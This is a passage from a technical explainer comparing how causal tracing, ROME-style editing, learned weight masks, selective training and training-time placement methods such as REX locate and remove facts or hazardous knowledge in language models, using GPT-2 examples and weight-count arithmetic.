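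All of these methods require developers to decide before pretraining which topics they may want to remove. A broad field such as virology is easy to name in advance, but a request to delete one person's address usually comes after the model has learned it.

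## How subnetwork unlearning differs from tracing and editing

Shankar and colleagues put localised editing in the same family as unlearning methods that train only selected weights, because all of them restrict which weights can change. They add that these methods assume one can isolate the targeted knowledge, which is only approximately true in large models. Within that family, though, the methods locate different things and change the model in different ways:

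| Approach | What it locates | Unit | New answer supplied? | Data needed | What changes | What the method itself checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal tracing | Activations | A hidden state at one token and layer, or the outputs of a few layers | No | A prompt that the model answers correctly | Nothing permanent | Whether restoring the activation brings the right answer back |
| ROME-type editing | Weights, in layers chosen beforehand | The output matrix of one or several MLP layers | Yes | The fact with its new answer, and general text | Almost every entry of the matrix | Whether the new answer becomes probable |
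| Learned-mask removal | Weights | A weight, neuron or attention head | No | Facts to forget, facts to keep and ordinary text | The selected weights become zero | Predictions on all three kinds of data |
| Selective training | Weights, sometimes chosen by way of activations | A weight, module or layer | Optional | A forget set and usually a retain set | The selected weights get new values | The forget and retain losses |
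| Training-time placement | Nothing, since the developer assigns the weights | Reserved attention heads and neurons | No | Labelled training data | The reserved weights learn the topic and then become zero | Whether the model works without the reserved weights |

ROME takes the location of an edit as an input, and Meng and colleagues used the same layer of GPT-2 XL for every edit. Mask learning searches for the location, although a new random seed gives a largely different one. Selective training can combine the two approaches. For example, Guo and colleagues used probes on activations to choose which layers to train.

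The word "mask" also has two meanings here. A learned mask acts on weights and is the same for every prompt. In Cloud and colleagues' gradient routing, masks act on gradients and can let through a fraction of a gradient, so their values need not be zero or one.

### Removing "the Space Needle is in Seattle"

Suppose that GPT-2 small completes "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle", and we want it to stop.

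Causal tracing needs only this prompt, the right answer and random noise. The prompt has seven tokens and the model has 12 layers, so there are 84 hidden states to restore. With ten samples of noise, that takes 840 restored runs. The result is a grid of 84 numbers. Tracing doesn't change the model, which still answers "Seattle". Researchers can at most use the grid to choose where to intervene, and the experiments of Hase and colleagues give little reason to do so for an individual fact.

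ROME requires a layer, statistics about that layer's keys, and a replacement answer. If we choose "Paris", we replace a true statement with a false one, which may be worse than leaving the fact alone. Choosing a refusal avoids this problem. In both cases, the edited layer adds a different vector at the token "le", but the old association probably survives elsewhere in the model. The edit also works in only one direction.

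A learned mask can be trained without choosing a replacement answer. Bayazit and colleagues train the mask to make all 50,257 tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary equally probable after the prompt. If training fully succeeded, the right answer would have a perplexity of 50,257, but on their WordNet facts it averaged only about 750. Such a mask would make "Seattle" less probable without specifying what the model should output instead. The model might output another city, or still output "Seattle" if no other word becomes more probable.

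We would also have to choose which related facts to protect and add them to the retain set. A retain set built like that of Bayazit and colleagues would not specifically protect the Space Needle's height or Seattle's other landmarks. They trained each weight mask on at least 11 facts, so removing just one would be a new use of their masks.

### Counting the changed weights

In GPT-2 small, ROME would edit one 3,072 by 768 matrix, which has 2,359,296 entries. The update is a column of 768 numbers times a row of 3,072 numbers, so 3,840 numbers determine the whole change. Each entry changes by the product of one number from the column and one from the row, so it stays the same only if one of them is zero. The update is therefore dense, usually changing all 2,359,296 entries. It is also low-rank, because every row of the update is a multiple of the same row.

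A mask, by contrast, zeroes a small share of the weights across several blocks and leaves the rest unchanged. Each block of GPT-2 small has 7,077,888 weights in its attention and MLP matrices, so the upper six blocks have about 42.5 million. At the average sparsity of 98.6% for the WordNet facts, the mask zeroes the other 1.4%, or about 595,000 weights, which is about a quarter as many as the ROME edit changes. A mask also changes fewer weights in GPT-2 XL, where removing 0.7% of the upper half zeroes about 5.2 million weights and a ROME edit alters up to 10.24 million.

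A change to only a few weights can still have high rank. A 768 by 768 matrix with ones on the diagonal and zeros everywhere else has full rank, 768, though only 0.13% of its entries are nonzero. A matrix filled entirely with ones has rank one. If a mask zeroed 1.4% of the weights in the matrix that ROME edits, spread evenly, it would zero about 33,000 entries, or 43 for each of the 768 outputs, and the change would almost certainly have full rank. Real masks are less even, but nothing in their training limits the rank. A change can also be both sparse and low-rank. For example, switching off one MLP neuron makes a rank-one change to this matrix by zeroing 768 entries, all in one value vector.

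Ordinary training can also produce sparse, high-rank changes. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (2025) found that reinforcement learning often left more than 70% of a model's weights unchanged, while the updates to individual matrices had nearly full rank.

The mask changes fewer weights than ROME, but ROME's change takes far less information to describe. Recording which weights a mask of this size selects requires about 4.5 million bits, while ROME's 3,840 numbers require about 123,000 bits at 32 bits each. The mask search has far more freedom to find a combination of weights that works, which is one reason to be careful about treating the weights it selects as the place where a fact is stored.

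ROME can change a weight by a tiny amount, and its formula minimizes the disturbance to the stored keys, whereas a mask can only remove a weight completely. Neither a low-rank update nor a small number of changed weights guarantees that the model keeps working. Some single ROME edits broke GPT-2 XL and GPT-J even though each had rank one.

The count can also overstate how many weights an edit depends on. Holmov and colleagues reversed most ROME edits in GPT-2 XL with a mask that zeroed only about a million of the 10.24 million weights in the edited matrix. An edit had raised perplexity on ordinary text from 17.8 to 44.5, and the mask lowered it to 25.7.

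### One fact or a collection

ROME computes its update with a formula, so editing one fact in GPT-2 XL takes only about two seconds on a single graphics processor. MEMIT can edit many facts together, but the rank of its update to a matrix can then be as high as the number of facts. In GPT-2 small, a batch of 768 facts could therefore reach full rank.

A mask takes much longer to find. Bayazit and colleagues trained for 40,000 steps on one processor for GPT-2 small, and for 60,000 steps on three for GPT-2 XL. Every step uses the whole set of target facts, so removing 40 facts takes about as many steps as removing 11. This suits removing a fixed collection better than handling requests one by one, because each new request needs another round of training. Combining separate masks would be quicker but, like repeated ROME edits, it risks damaging other knowledge.

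The methods also differ in how they protect the rest of the model's knowledge. ROME doesn't need a list of facts to keep, because it relies on the covariance of the layer's keys, which one can compute once and reuse for every edit to that layer. But relying on the covariance also makes it hard to choose particular facts to protect.

A mask depends much more on its retain set. In GPT-2 small, every training step included 250 of the 9,751 WordNet facts to keep, so training covered the full list about a thousand times. Bayazit and colleagues then looked for a stage of training at which perplexity had risen by at least 35 on the target facts, at most 5 on other facts and at most 1 on ordinary text. If no stage qualified, they relaxed the limits on side effects in steps, and if still none did, they used the final mask. ROME has no such selection step, so the edited model must be tested to find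 out whether facts about other Seattle landmarks changed.

### Which parts of the network each method can reach

Causal tracing can measure the effects of both attention and MLP layers. ROME changes only the output matrix of an MLP layer, so it cannot alter an association stored in attention weights and can at most outweigh it.

Meng and colleagues tried editing attention by fine-tuning the attention weights in layer 33 of GPT-2 XL to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The model repeated the new location when given the original prompt, but when asked "What is the Eiffel Tower?" it still wrote about Paris. After a ROME edit to the MLP layer, its answer to that question also reflected the new location. Meng and colleagues took this as support for their account of recall in the middle MLP layers. But the two edits used different methods as well as changing different parts of the model, so the comparison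 can't show which difference caused the result.

A third of the weights that a learned mask can select are attention weights, and Bayazit and colleagues' masks were densest there. This is compatible with ROME's success, because an editing method has to insert an answer that later layers will use however the prompt is worded, while a mask only has to interrupt recall somewhere, even in very late layers. Masks confined to the top three of GPT-2 small's 12 blocks raised perplexity on the target facts by 1,185 on average, compared with 870 for masks over the top six, though the results varied a great deal between runs. The top three blocks are well above the middle layers that tracing usually identifies and ROME usually edits.

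The masks did not cover embeddings, biases, normalisation layers or the lower half of the network. Selective training has no such fixed limits, but it also cannot change any parameters it freezes.

### Where the categories overlap

An editor comes close to an unlearning method if its new answer is empty. Lin, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ZeroUnlearn*, edit a fact so that the model produces an end-of-text token instead of an answer. They also remove the edited layer's original output for that fact. Let $M_f$ hold the original outputs for all the facts to forget. The new matrix is

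$$\tilde{W} = P\tilde{D}W, \qquad M_f^\top P = 0$$

where $P$ is a projection that deletes every direction in $M_f$, and a formula similar to MEMIT's gives $\tilde{D}$. AlphaEdit also uses a projection, but on the keys, to protect old facts. Here the projection acts on the outputs, to remove them.

Since $M_f^\top\tilde{W}k = 0$ for every key $k$, the layer can no longer write in the deleted directions for any prompt, including prompts about other landmarks in Seattle. Deleting one fact from GPT-2 small would remove one of the layer's 768 output directions. The number of directions removed grows with the number of facts, and Lin and colleagues offer a separate gradient-descent version for larger sets. They describe a setting where only the forget set is available, but the method also uses 100,000 samples of general text to protect other knowledge.

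For one fact, the formula gives a weight change of rank two at most. One part deletes the old output and the other adds the new one. So the change still looks like a ROME edit, although its purpose is removal. Other layers can also still supply "Seattle".

Some editing methods do not change the model's weights. *Investigating Model Editing for Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) includes IKE (In-Context Knowledge Editing), which puts demonstrations of the new answer in front of each prompt. This can only suppress a fact, and only while the demonstrations are present.

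Removing a subnetwork is also closely related to training it. Both start by selecting weights, and removal is the special case where every selected weight is set to zero. WAGLE uses its mask to choose which weights to fine-tune, but the same mask could be used to remove them. However, a mask that works well for removal may not work well for training. Bayazit and colleagues chose weights whose removal suppresses an answer, so we can't infer from their selection what would happen if those weights took other values.

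Placement can also start after a model has been trained. In *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026) present REX, a method for mixture-of-experts models. In these models, each layer has many small feed-forward networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. REX copies the experts that the model uses more for hazardous text than for general text, and weakens the originals. Further training on hazardous text updates only the copies, while training on general text updates only the original experts. Deleting the copies then removes much of the hazardous knowledge. In Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, deleting them lowered accuracy on biosecurity questions by 48.4 points and changed the MMLU score by less than 3 points.

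The copies partly relearn the knowledge while the original experts gradually lose it, although Jin and colleagues describe this as relocating knowledge. Attention layers stay frozen during this stage and may keep some of the knowledge, so REX finishes with a light round of RMU. Shilov and colleagues mention an earlier method of placement after training, Redirection for Erasing Memory, which moves unwanted knowledge into newly added neurons.

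After fine-tuning on 250 million tokens, accuracy on the biosecurity questions rose from 32.4% to 42.8% with REX and from 44.1% to 78.3% with RMU alone. But REX puts the extra experts back for the fine-tuning and deletes them again afterwards, so they can absorb hazardous knowledge that would otherwise return to the rest of the model. Someone who downloads the public version would not have those experts, so the comparison doesn't show how well the model would resist their fine-tuning.
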